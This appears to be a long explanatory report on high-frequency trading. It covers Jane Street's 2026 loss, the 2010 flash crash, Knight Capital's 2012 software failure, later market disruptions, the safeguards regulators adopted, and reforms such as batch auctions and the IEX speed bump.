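These were directional bets, so reaction time mattered little. A firm that holds $30 billion of shares during a month when they fall 27% loses about $8 billion, whether its computers react in a microsecond or a minute. Fast market makers usually avoid such losses by holding small positions briefly.

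Other evidence from that summer suggests that fast trading was not the cause. Turner Batty, a partner at Jane Street, told staff that the firm's short-horizon trading "seems more profitable than ever". Batty had an obvious reason to reassure them, but rivals' results support the claim. HRT did not expect similar losses, and HRT and Citadel Securities each took in more than $3 billion in the third quarter.

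The boundary is less clear for the $8 billion than for the stake in the fund. A firm that provides liquidity over weeks buys when others are selling, so it may end up owning a lot of whatever is falling. Some of the Asian positions could have begun that way, but the loss would still have come from holding too much of them or holding them too long.

Reports disagree about the period covered by Jane Street's revenue figure after the loss. The *Financial Times* wrote that the firm had earned more than $40 billion in "the year to Friday" (14 August), which can mean either the year so far or the previous twelve months. *Securities Times* took it to mean twelve months, but Sen (2026), in *Exclusive-Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, reported the figure as "year to date", and Doherty and colleagues wrote "so far this year".

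The total almost certainly covers 2026 to date, because two news agencies, each citing a person with knowledge of the results, described it in words that rule out a twelve-month period. That would mean Jane Street earned about $39 billion between April and mid-August, before subtracting the July loss, compared with $16.1 billion in the first quarter. A twelve-month total would require only about $20 billion, because it would include the record last quarter of 2025. The higher figure is still believable, since HRT's revenue rose by 78% from the first quarter to the second, and Jane Street had large gains on AI investments on top of its trading.

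Outsiders will find such questions harder to settle because Jane Street's new loans came from a small group of private lenders and, according to eFinancialCareers, free it from having to disclose its profits publicly. The loans also cost the firm about $200 million a year more than the debt they replaced.

### Was speed the foothold?

Fast trading may have mattered most as a way to get started. On this argument, a firm that was early and fast earned money when races were easy to win, hired good engineers with it, built connections to dozens of markets, and then used all of this for slower and larger trades. The firm could keep these other advantages even if it lost its lead in speed.

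Today's leaders, Jane Street, Citadel Securities and HRT, were all in business before high-frequency revenue peaked in 2009. A small group that included Robert Granieri, a former trader at Susquehanna, started Jane Street in 2000, and Citadel Securities and HRT both date from 2002. No firm founded since 2009 has joined them at the top of the table. Newcomers in Sweden and in the S&P 500 future had also struggled against established firms.

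HRT is the best evidence. It was built around high-frequency trading, survived the years in which GETCO and others sold their businesses, and now has $20 billion to trade with. Years of quoting on many exchanges would have given it detailed order records, engineers who could automate trading, and systems for controlling risk across markets. All of these are useful for machine learning, and a rival could not quickly buy them.

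Most of that $20 billion in capital is recent, though, so little of it can have come from the fast years. TABB estimated that the whole industry's revenue from US stocks was only $1 billion to $2 billion a year between 2012 and 2017. HRT took in about $27 billion in revenue from the start of 2024 to March 2026. If it kept 65% of that as profit, as it did in early 2026, it made about $17 billion in just over two years, before any payments to its owners. Speed may still have helped HRT build the business that earned this money.

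Jane Street and Citadel Securities fit the foothold argument less well. Jane Street was best known for its skill in valuing funds, and its largest recent gains and losses came partly from investments it held for months. Citadel Securities began as part of Griffin's business, alongside an established hedge fund, and built a position in retail orders that depends on relationships with brokers. Both firms needed fast systems, but there is little evidence that they grew because they were faster than their rivals. Speed also doesn't explain why Jane Street earned three times as much as either of the others in 2025.

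The firms that relied most on speed mostly did worse. GETCO and several others had given up their independence or sold their trading businesses before 2019. Virtu survived and made good profits, but in the second quarter of 2026 its market making earned far less than HRT's trading. Part of the gap may reflect how the owners used their money, because Virtu spent heavily on buying other companies and has public shareholders, while Jane Street could keep its profits for trading. The comparison also leaves out firms that bet on long forecasts and failed, because they have no revenue to report.

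On balance, speed seems to have helped HRT get established and to have been an entry requirement for the other two, while capital and forecasts explain most of the growth after 2019. Talent mattered in both periods. Trading firms and hedge funds compete for the same mathematicians and physicists, and Davies reports that Citadel Securities paid its staff an average of more than $2 million in 2025. A small firm whose main advantage was a fast connection would struggle to match that pay.

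Capital also lets firms make trades that speed alone could not get them. When Situational Awareness had to sell at the end of July, Citadel's hedge fund bought its listed shares at a discount of about 10%. According to *Securities Times*, Citadel's main fund had gained about 0.45% that month before the purchase and finished the month up 5.9%. The seller needed a buyer that could take most of a very large portfolio at short notice, and few firms had enough money to do so.

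## Flash crashes, trading errors and the safeguards that followed

Jane Street's July 2026 loss came from positions it had held for weeks or months. Fast trading can also go wrong within minutes, either when many firms' programs react to one another or when one firm's program sends orders that nobody intended. Many American safeguards for automated trading followed two such failures, on 6 May 2010 and 1 August 2012.

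### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very large fall in price that happens within minutes and mostly reverses soon afterwards. The name comes from the crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, dropped about 1,000 points that day, most of it in under five minutes, and recovered that sudden loss over the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin note in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that no economic or company news explained the move.

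Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of fears about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts in Chicago, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. Aldrich and colleagues identify the seller as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to make up 9% of trading volume, measured over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale would finish. These details come from a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report at length in *The Flash Crash*, their 2017 study of the futures market.

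Tying the pace of the sale to trading volume was dangerous because the program would sell faster even if volume rose without any new buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 40,000, the program sells 3,600. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute. According to the joint report, the same company had needed more than five hours to sell that many earlier in the year.

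| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 | The steep part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade 27,000 futures contracts, but their combined holding grows by only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange pauses trading in the future |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the future soon starts to recover |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, go from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 |
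| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The future is almost back at its earlier price |

High-frequency firms were among the first buyers of the contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so within minutes they were selling too, and in the last seconds before the pause they sold mostly to one another. The joint report compares this to a game of hot potato.

Meanwhile, the buyers were disappearing. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, gave the number of contracts that traders were offering to buy across all prices in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. It was about 100,000 at the start of the day, under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 just before the pause. The usual signs of trouble were missing, because the spread stayed narrow even as the price plunged and the number of offers close to the current price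 was stable for most of the afternoon. Only the offers further away had gone, and those offers stop a fall once the nearest ones run out.

The five-second pause was automatic. The exchange's computer checks for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each one that executes can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If a chain would move the S&P 500 future by more than six index points, the computer suspends trading. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading then restarts with an auction at a single price. The future had fallen 5.1% between 2:32 and the pause, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

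Individual shares fell furthest after the futures contract had begun to recover. The SEC's teams interviewed the firms that had stopped trading, and Berman reports that many had hit their own limits on losses, positions or system capacity. The firms could not tell whether prices were moving that fast or their data were wrong, and either was a reason to stop. Shares in the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, when almost 500,000 traded. Berman found it remarkable that nobody in the market would spend about $25 million to buy at a 23% discount. The shares rose by more than a quarter in the following five minutes.

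The one-cent trades came from "stub quotes". Market makers that had to keep quotes in the book, but did not want to trade, posted prices that they expected nobody to reach. On 6 May the book emptied, and orders to sell at any price were filled at these quotes. Orders to buy could be filled at very high stub quotes, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them afterwards. Many of the trades came from small investors' orders, including stop orders that the fall had triggered.

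### What the fastest accounts did

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every trade in the S&P 500 future from 3 to 6 May, showing the accounts on both sides and which one had accepted the other's offer. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how each one traded.

| Class | How the study defines it |
|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 busiest accounts among those that buy and sell all day but hold little |
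| Market makers | The other accounts that trade in this way |
| Fundamental buyers and sellers | Accounts that end the day having bought or sold, on balance, at least 15% of what they traded |
| Small traders | Accounts that trade fewer than 10 contracts |
| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, including firms that trade futures against shares |

The researchers chose the accounts in the first two classes from their trading on 3 to 5 May. An account that normally held little but built up a large position during the crash would therefore have stayed in its class. On those three days the high-frequency accounts did 34% of all trading, and the market makers, who had about twelve times as many accounts, did 10%.

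The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought. Both high-frequency traders and market makers keep their positions small, and even at their largest holdings they could have absorbed less than a sixth of the excess. Opportunistic traders took most of it. They were probably buying futures while selling shares or funds, which would have spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

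The researchers then looked at how each group's holdings moved with the price from one second to the next. In normal trading, market makers bought as the price fell, as textbook theory predicts, while high-frequency accounts did the opposite and bought just before the price rose. While prices collapsed, this relationship changed measurably for the market makers but not for the high-frequency accounts, and the joint report found that fewer market makers were active.

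In a second test, just before the best asking price rose, high-frequency accounts bought 58% of the last 100 contracts that traders took at the old price, against 34% at other times. Of the first 100 contracts taken at the new price, they bought only 15%, but they had posted 38% of the offers. So they bought up the last contracts offered at the old price and were then among the first to sell at the new one. This fits sniping much better than traditional market making, and they traded in a similar way on the day of the crash.

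In a version of their paper revised in May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts at the best prices and by selling their own holdings when buyers were scarce. Shortly before the pause, the traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell sharply as they did. In the later, published version, the researchers say only that the traders' behaviour stayed the same.

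The two versions conflict less than they seem to. Taking the last 100 contracts at a price costs other traders very little when another 500 stand a quarter of a point away, but the same habit helps to empty the book when only about 1,000 contracts are left in it. The 2014 version explains the damage more convincingly, although the evidence for it is mostly about timing. The data also leave out orders that did not trade, so they cannot show whether the high-frequency accounts withdrew offers they would normally have left standing.

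The evidence for shares is similar. Berman reports that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded that day, about as much as usual. When these firms accepted other traders' offers, they had been buying and selling about equally, but in the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m. they shifted to mostly selling, as did the rest of the market. They traded much less afterwards. Berman rejects both the claim that they set off the selling and that they steadied prices.

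### Other explanations for the crash

The large sale cannot fully explain the crash. It made up 1.3% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. Roughly half of it came after 2:45, when the program sold about 7,000 contracts a minute, more than twice its earlier rate. The price still rose because buyers had returned. A full explanation must also account for why they had left.

One explanation is that the flow of orders had been one-sided for hours. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara divided the day's trading into blocks of equal volume and measured the gap between buying and selling in each. In a block of 1,000 contracts, the measure is zero if the traders who accept offers buy 500 and sell 500, and 0.8 if they buy 100 and sell 900. A market maker that repeatedly sees such high values will suspect that the sellers know something and will offer less. According to Kirilenko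 and colleagues' summary of the study, the measure was abnormally high well before the crash. That fits the decline in offers to buy, which had halved before the big sale began. But Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later found that the measure peaked after the crash and that much of its movement simply follows trading volume and volatility, so it is more useful for describing a market under strain than for warning of a crash.

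Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the split between markets. They obtained Waddell & Reed's trading records and argue that the normal link between the future and SPY may have broken during the crash. This would matter a great deal if, as the account data suggest, traders who worked in both markets were absorbing most of the sale, because once they stopped, sellers in Chicago could no longer reach buyers in New York. Another study found that trading in the funds whose prices fell to stub quotes was spread over more venues. But most of the firms the SEC interviewed said that problems sending orders between exchanges had not made them stop trading.

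Five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in London. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders overestimate the interest in selling. His program kept large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them whenever the market came near. The government's experts argued that an excess of sell orders pushes prices down, and that Sarao had therefore contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016.

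His plea establishes what he did, but not what effect it had. Using every order-book message for the futures contract, Aldrich and colleagues confirm that sell orders deep in the book built up in the hour before the crash, as the charges claimed. But across a range of days, they found that such imbalances had almost no effect on later prices. According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao had also switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The researchers consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they cannot rule out that some firm's program was tracking the deep orders and left the market because of them.

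They side with the joint report, which blames a large and clumsy sale in a market that was already thin. That is still the best-supported account, and the least comforting, because neither such sales nor thin markets are rare. In their simulation, crashes become more likely as fast traders who take offers grow in number relative to slower investors who have a view of what the shares are worth.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

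On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The loss did not require a large sale or a nervous market. It was almost three times the 2011 net income of GETCO, with which Knight later merged. The details of the incident come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

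The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code to take part. The code belonged in a router, a program that receives a customer's order and sends smaller orders to exchanges until it has filled the original. The trouble had been building for nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
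- In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the old function again.
- In 2012 the new code reused the marker on an order that had once switched Power Peg on.
- In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed one. Nobody checked.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, marked orders activated Power Peg, which no longer had the counter that would have stopped it when an order was filled. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 per order and nearly 1,500 a second. After about 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold short $3.15 billion.

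Knight's trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices and some better. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares then piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, but it was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The firm's monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, raised no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

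Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the open but could not tell where they came from, because the account collected leftover positions from several systems. Engineers searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That left the old code on those servers, and orders began to trigger Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for when its engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

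People at Knight took a normal amount of time to understand a confusing fault, but the delay was ruinous because the firm was losing an average of $10 million a minute. They needed to stop trading before they understood the fault, and only an automatic limit or a strict rule could have ensured that. A year earlier, Knight had lost $7.5 million when a trading desk quoted prices based on test data, and it had fixed only that particular problem.

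### Treasuries in 2014 and European shares in 2022

US government bonds are among the world's most heavily traded securities, and people had assumed they were too liquid for a flash crash. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 16 basis points and came back. (A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a flash rally of about 1.4% in the note's price.) Five US agencies reported jointly in 2015 that they had found no single cause, no large order like Waddell & Reed's and no news big enough to explain the move. Banks responded by quoting wider spreads. High-frequency firms kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller amounts, so, as in 2010, the spread alone was a poor guide to how much anyone could trade.

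A bank trader's typing error, rather than a high-frequency firm, started the European flash crash of 2 May 2022. The trader, at Citigroup in London, wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the amount into the field for the number of units and created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program meant to spread the sale over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. They found that the trader had been able to dismiss a 711-line warning after being shown only the first 18 lines.

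Less than 1% of the order was executed, but that was enough to disturb markets across a continent. Fewer people than usual were trading because it was a public holiday in Britain.

### Whether fast firms stay in extreme moves

These cases are too few and too unusual to show what high-frequency firms do when prices jump. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, examined thousands of sudden moves in large Nasdaq stocks in 2008 and 2009, most of them far smaller than a flash crash. High-frequency firms typically bought from other traders who were pushing the price down, or sold to those who were pushing it up. They did so whether or not the price later reversed, so they were not trading only when it was safe.

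When several stocks made extreme moves at the same moment, however, high-frequency firms took more liquidity than they supplied. Their risk limits may explain this. A firm that buys one falling share adds a small risk to a portfolio of thousands of positions. But if many shares fall together, as almost everything did on 6 May 2010, the firm soon holds one large bet on the whole market, reaches its risk limit and has to sell.

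The study has limits. Its data cover only trading on Nasdaq, so a firm that was buying there could have been selling on another exchange. The data also come from a time when the industry was younger.

*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) estimates high-frequency firms' activity in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023, using a machine-learning model trained on 2009 data that identified such firms. Spreads were narrower where these firms supplied more liquidity and wider where they took more. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a longer crisis than a flash crash, spreads widened everywhere, but the link between the firms' supply of liquidity and narrower spreads became 28% stronger.

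The estimates assume that fast trading showed up in public data the same way in 2020 as in 2009. The researchers tested this assumption on French shares, where a model trained on 2009 data worked as well for 2017 as for 2010. If the estimates are right, a crisis that lasts for weeks is less dangerous in this respect than one that lasts for minutes. Over weeks, a market maker can charge a wider spread, earn more on each trade and keep trading, as Virtu did in 2020, but a firm that reaches its risk limit at 2:44 p.m. has no time to adjust this way.

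### Safeguards and the failures they answer

| Safeguard | What it does | Failure that it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands | Prevent trades in a share too far from its recent average price | Accenture at one cent |
| Market-wide halts | Stop trading in all US shares after a large fall in the S&P 500 | Buyers leaving every share at once |
| Pre-trade risk checks | Reject orders that are too large, look like duplicates or would take a firm past its capital limit | Knight's 4 million trades |
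| Kill switches | Cancel a firm's standing orders and block new ones | Knight's engineers searching for a fault while the router traded |
| Algorithm testing | Requires firms to try out programs before they trade for real | Programs that behave in ways their owners did not expect |

The first response to the 2010 crash was a five-minute trading pause for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. Berman reported that the pause had been triggered in about a dozen stocks in its first months. A committee advising the SEC and the CFTC wanted to keep such pauses in a revised form, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The original design was weak because a pause could begin only after a trade at an absurd price, and a single mistaken trade could stop a healthy market.

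Price bands, which began to replace the pauses in 2013, block trades outside a set range before they happen. For most large companies the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can buy it above $42 or sell it below $38. Trading pauses for five minutes only if the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, so a brief gap in the order book can fill without a halt. The SEC also banned stub quotes, so there should be no one-cent quotes for an order to trade against.

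Market-wide trading halts already existed in 2010, but none was triggered on 6 May because the first required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell slightly less than that. Under the thresholds in force since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020. Trading resumed in good order each time, although the index still closed 12% down on 16 March. The halts are meant to give people time to find buyers and check their data, and prices should keep falling afterwards if the news is bad enough.

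Pre-trade checks take time, so a firm that skipped them could win races by a few microseconds. In 2010 the SEC therefore required all brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order, including orders from customers who had previously sent them straight through. A rule that slows every firm equally doesn't change which is fastest, whereas a firm that added the checks on its own would have risked losing races.

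That rule was already in force when Knight failed. The firm had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied, and its chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the error. In the review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, and it paid $12 million (SEC, 2013). Other firms probably learned more from Knight's $460 million loss than from the penalty.

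Citigroup's error is the clearest evidence of how well such checks work. The checks succeeded in blocking more than half of an impossibly large order, but they let through an amount more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. A fixed limit on order size that nobody could override would have blocked the whole order.

Kill switches address Knight's other problem by letting an exchange or a broker cut off a firm at once, before anyone understands the fault. If Knight had been cut off after one minute, it would have held about $150 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion, assuming it traded at its average rate. But a kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and somebody has to decide to use it. That decision is hard because a disconnected market maker cannot sell what it holds or withdraw from risks in other markets in an orderly way.

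European law has the most extensive testing requirements. Since January 2018, MiFID II has required firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from the live market, check that they work with each exchange's systems, and release them under preset limits on the size and number of orders. Firms must also have a kill switch and review their systems every year. Knight's new code worked, so testing it would not have been enough to prevent the firm's losses. Limits on the release, or a second technician to check the servers, would have been more likely to prevent them.

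There is little firm evidence on how many crashes these rules have prevented, because a crash that does not happen leaves no record. Supporters of the rules most often cite the five-second pause in Chicago, because prices began to recover as soon as it ended. The CFTC told a hearing soon afterwards that the pause had come "at a critical moment". Kirilenko and colleagues used it in 2014 to argue for more short pauses, each followed by an auction, so that buyers would return together instead of waiting for one another.

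Aldrich and colleagues found another possible reason for the recovery. At about the time the crash started, public reports of trades in SPY began to arrive later and later, so people who relied on them saw increasingly outdated prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. This happened within moments of the pause, so timing alone cannot show which of the two caused the recovery. The researchers describe their explanation as preliminary. One weakness is that most of the firms that supplied liquidity told the SEC that they used the exchanges' direct feeds, which did not have this fault. The pause remains the more likely cause, but the evidence for it comes from a single case.

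### When halts spread the trouble

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares overnight, American shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds were affected most, and some traded far below the value of the shares they held.

The pauses were partly responsible. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, and others paused soon after opening. If a tenth of a fund's holdings have no current price, a market maker cannot value the fund precisely or protect itself by selling those shares, so it quotes a very wide spread or stops quoting. Investors' sell orders then push the fund's price down until it hits its own price band and the fund pauses as well.

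Reopening after a pause could trigger further pauses. Suppose trading in a fund worth $100 pauses as the price falls, then reopens at $80 because few buyers have arrived in time for the auction. The new price band is centred on $80, or slightly higher as the average catches up. When more buyers arrive and the price rises towards $100, it hits the top of the band and trading pauses again. Some funds paused several times this way while their prices were only returning to normal.

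The exchanges then changed how they restart trading in a share or fund after a pause. When buy and sell orders are far out of balance, they now extend the pause and widen the range of acceptable prices in steps until the orders can be matched.

The system that calculates and publishes the bands for shares listed in New York can also fail. On 3 June 2024, a fault in it set off trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, which had been trading at more than $600,000 each, appeared at $185.10. The exchange cancelled the trades and found that a new software release may have caused the fault.

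## Attempts to make speed less valuable

Trading halts and risk checks limit the damage fast trading can do but do not change the reward for being first. Other reforms try to reduce that reward. An exchange or a regulator can make traders compete on price instead of speed, delay some messages, charge for cancelled orders or tax each trade. Some of these measures hurt market makers more than the snipers they are meant to stop.

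### Auctions that replace the race

In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at one price. Arriving early within the interval brings no advantage.

In the race of August 2011, a market maker in New York was offering 5,000 shares of SPY at $112.40 when news from Chicago made them worth $112.65. If two snipers hear the news in a continuous market, the first to arrive pays $112.40 a share and makes $1,250. An auction holds both orders until the interval ends, and the higher bid wins. The next table assumes that the winner pays the losing bid, or the market maker's asking price if nobody else has bid.

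| Sniper X bids | Sniper Y bids | Price | Winner's gain on 5,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $112.65 | $112.40 | $1,250 |
| $112.50 | $112.65 | $112.50 | $750 |
| $112.60 | $112.65 | $112.60 | $250 |
| $112.65 | $112.65 | $112.65 | $0 |

A sniper that bids low loses to one that bids more, so both bid close to $112.65 and the profit from sniping disappears. The market maker gets the new price even if it never tried to cancel its old quote. Ending the races this way would produce the 17% reduction in the cost of liquidity that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for London.

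As the first row of the table shows, a sniper that alone hears the news before the auction closes keeps the whole $1,250, so critics argue that firms would race to the deadline. Budish replies that this race would matter far less often. Suppose there is an auction every 100 milliseconds, and news from Chicago takes 4.25 milliseconds by microwave and 6.5 by cable. The microwave user has an advantage only when the price jumps between 6.5 and 4.25 milliseconds before the deadline, because everyone hears about earlier jumps in time and nobody hears about later ones. That window is 2.25% of the interval, and with one auction a second it would be about 0.2%. Even in that window, two firms with microwave links would have to bid against each other.

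Longer intervals weaken the deadline race further, but they make investors wait and leave prices out of date. Aldridge considers out-of-date prices the main drawback of batching, since no trade can set a new price between auctions. The average wait is half the interval. A wait of 50 milliseconds is trivial for a pension fund, but half a minute could matter a great deal to a market maker that has just sold shares and needs to buy a hedge. Adadurov and colleagues cite an estimate by Daniel Fricke and Austin Gerig that the best interval for a typical S&P 500 share is a few seconds. Jagannathan finds that one-minute auctions would make crashes much less severe, so the best interval depends on the problem an exchange is trying to solve.

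Another objection is that traders would leave an exchange that switched to auctions and go to continuous ones, but in the theory of Budish, Lee and Shim they would move to the auctions. In that theory, exchanges don't switch only because others might copy them. Budish therefore suggests that a modest push from regulators might be enough to get a first exchange to try auctions.

Europe already has periodic auctions, but they run alongside continuous markets. According to Aldridge, the European markets regulator found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. The auctions therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if a whole market switched to periodic auctions.

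### Taiwan's switch away from auctions

The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which moved in the opposite direction on 23 March 2020, switching from matching orders every five seconds to continuous trading. The exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give investors more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020).

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared shares in Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar shares in Korea, which had faced the pandemic at about the same time but had not changed its trading system. To avoid the worst of the market panic, they compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020.

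| Basis points of the value traded | Before | After | Estimated effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to better-timed traders | 4.66 | 8.43 | up 36.4% |
| What market makers had left for costs and profit | 17.73 | 15.07 | down 10.9% |
| Effective spread, the sum of the two | 22.4 | 23.5 | up 5.1% |

Market makers' losses rose sharply, as the sniping model predicts. The rise in investors' costs is less certain. The first two percentages, applied to the averages before the switch, imply a rise of 1.7 basis points and a fall of 1.9, which would leave the effective spread slightly lower. The 5.1% increase comes from a separate regression. If it is right, an investor paid about 57 Taiwan dollars more on a trade of a million, compared with the 3,000 that sellers in Taiwan pay in tax on the same amount.

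The change also depended on how heavily a share was traded. In the least-traded third of the sample, other costs fell enough to cancel out the extra losses to better-timed traders. Total trading volume rose, and Indriawan and colleagues think sniping was probably the reason. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, so they may prefer continuous trading even where it costs investors more.

Other studies found benefits from the switch to continuous trading. According to Aldridge's summary, a 2026 study by Yi-Tsung Lee, Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang found that liquidity and price efficiency improved for small and medium-sized companies. It also found that faster traders captured more of the gains and that individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) found that spreads narrowed and the number of shares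 on offer more than doubled. The TRADE reported that the firm also credited continuous trading with steadier prices and cheaper capital for companies.

Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, and its results for spreads and depth are the opposite of those of Indriawan and colleagues. Some of the difference may come from measurement, because an auction has no standing quotes while orders accumulate, and researchers have to infer the spread from the orders left unfilled afterwards. The switch also came after two weeks in which Taiwanese shares had lost $340 billion in value, so researchers who start their comparison in March could attribute the market's recovery to continuous trading.

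The two academic studies are easier to reconcile. Continuous trading did the most harm in busy shares, where sniping is most common, while quiet shares may gain from letting a buyer trade as soon as a seller appears. Neither study closely tests Budish's proposed reform, because Taiwan's interval was five seconds, fifty times as long as the tenth of a second Budish proposes.

### The IEX speed bump

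A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange deliberately adds to some or all orders. The best-known one belongs to IEX, a US exchange that opened in 2016. Incoming orders pass through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

On its own, the coil would not change who wins a race, because it delays the market maker's cancellation as much as the snipers' orders. The protection comes from IEX's software on the other side of the coil, which receives prices from other exchanges without the delay and moves certain quotes when those prices seem about to change.

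Suppose a price changes at another exchange in New Jersey. A sniper's order takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX and another 350 to pass through the coil, so it arrives after 550 microseconds. If IEX's software receives the news after 250 microseconds, it moves the stale quote 300 microseconds before the order arrives. A faster link would not help the sniper, because even an order that reached the coil instantly would emerge 100 microseconds too late. The delay is 350 microseconds because it has to be longer than the time news takes to reach IEX. Travel times between the New Jersey data centres range from 185 to 341 microseconds, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

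The software has to guess when a price is about to change. If it guesses wrong, an investor who tries to buy at the price on the screen may miss the trade because IEX has moved the price. According to PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 IEX filing, the signal is 67% accurate and is on for 0.368% of the trading day, or about 86 seconds in six and a half hours. Most investors will therefore seldom trade while it is on, whereas snipers trade at exactly those moments.

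IEX reports that it handled 4.3% of all US share trading in the third quarter of 2026, and 13.5% of exchange trading in S&P 500 companies during regular hours, up from 9.0% in the first half of 2025. The delay has not driven investors away, but ten years after IEX opened, most trading still takes place elsewhere. Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, studied IEX's first months as an exchange in 2016 and found no harm to the quality of the wider market. There is less evidence on how much investors have saved, partly because snipers can still trade against stale quotes on every other exchange.

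### Delays for one side only

Some exchanges delay orders that would trade against a quote but let market makers cancel their quotes immediately. This changes the payoff more directly than IEX's design does. In the sniping model, a market maker with a long enough head start never loses the race to cancel, so the half-spread in the running example would fall from one cent to zero.

The objection is that such a delay also protects market makers from ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges each offer 1,000 at $10.02. The fund sends orders to all three at once. Two execute immediately, but the third is delayed by a few milliseconds. The market maker on the slow exchange sees the other trades, guesses that a large buyer is active and cancels its offer. The fund has to buy its last 1,000 shares at a higher price, even though no public news had made the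 quote stale.

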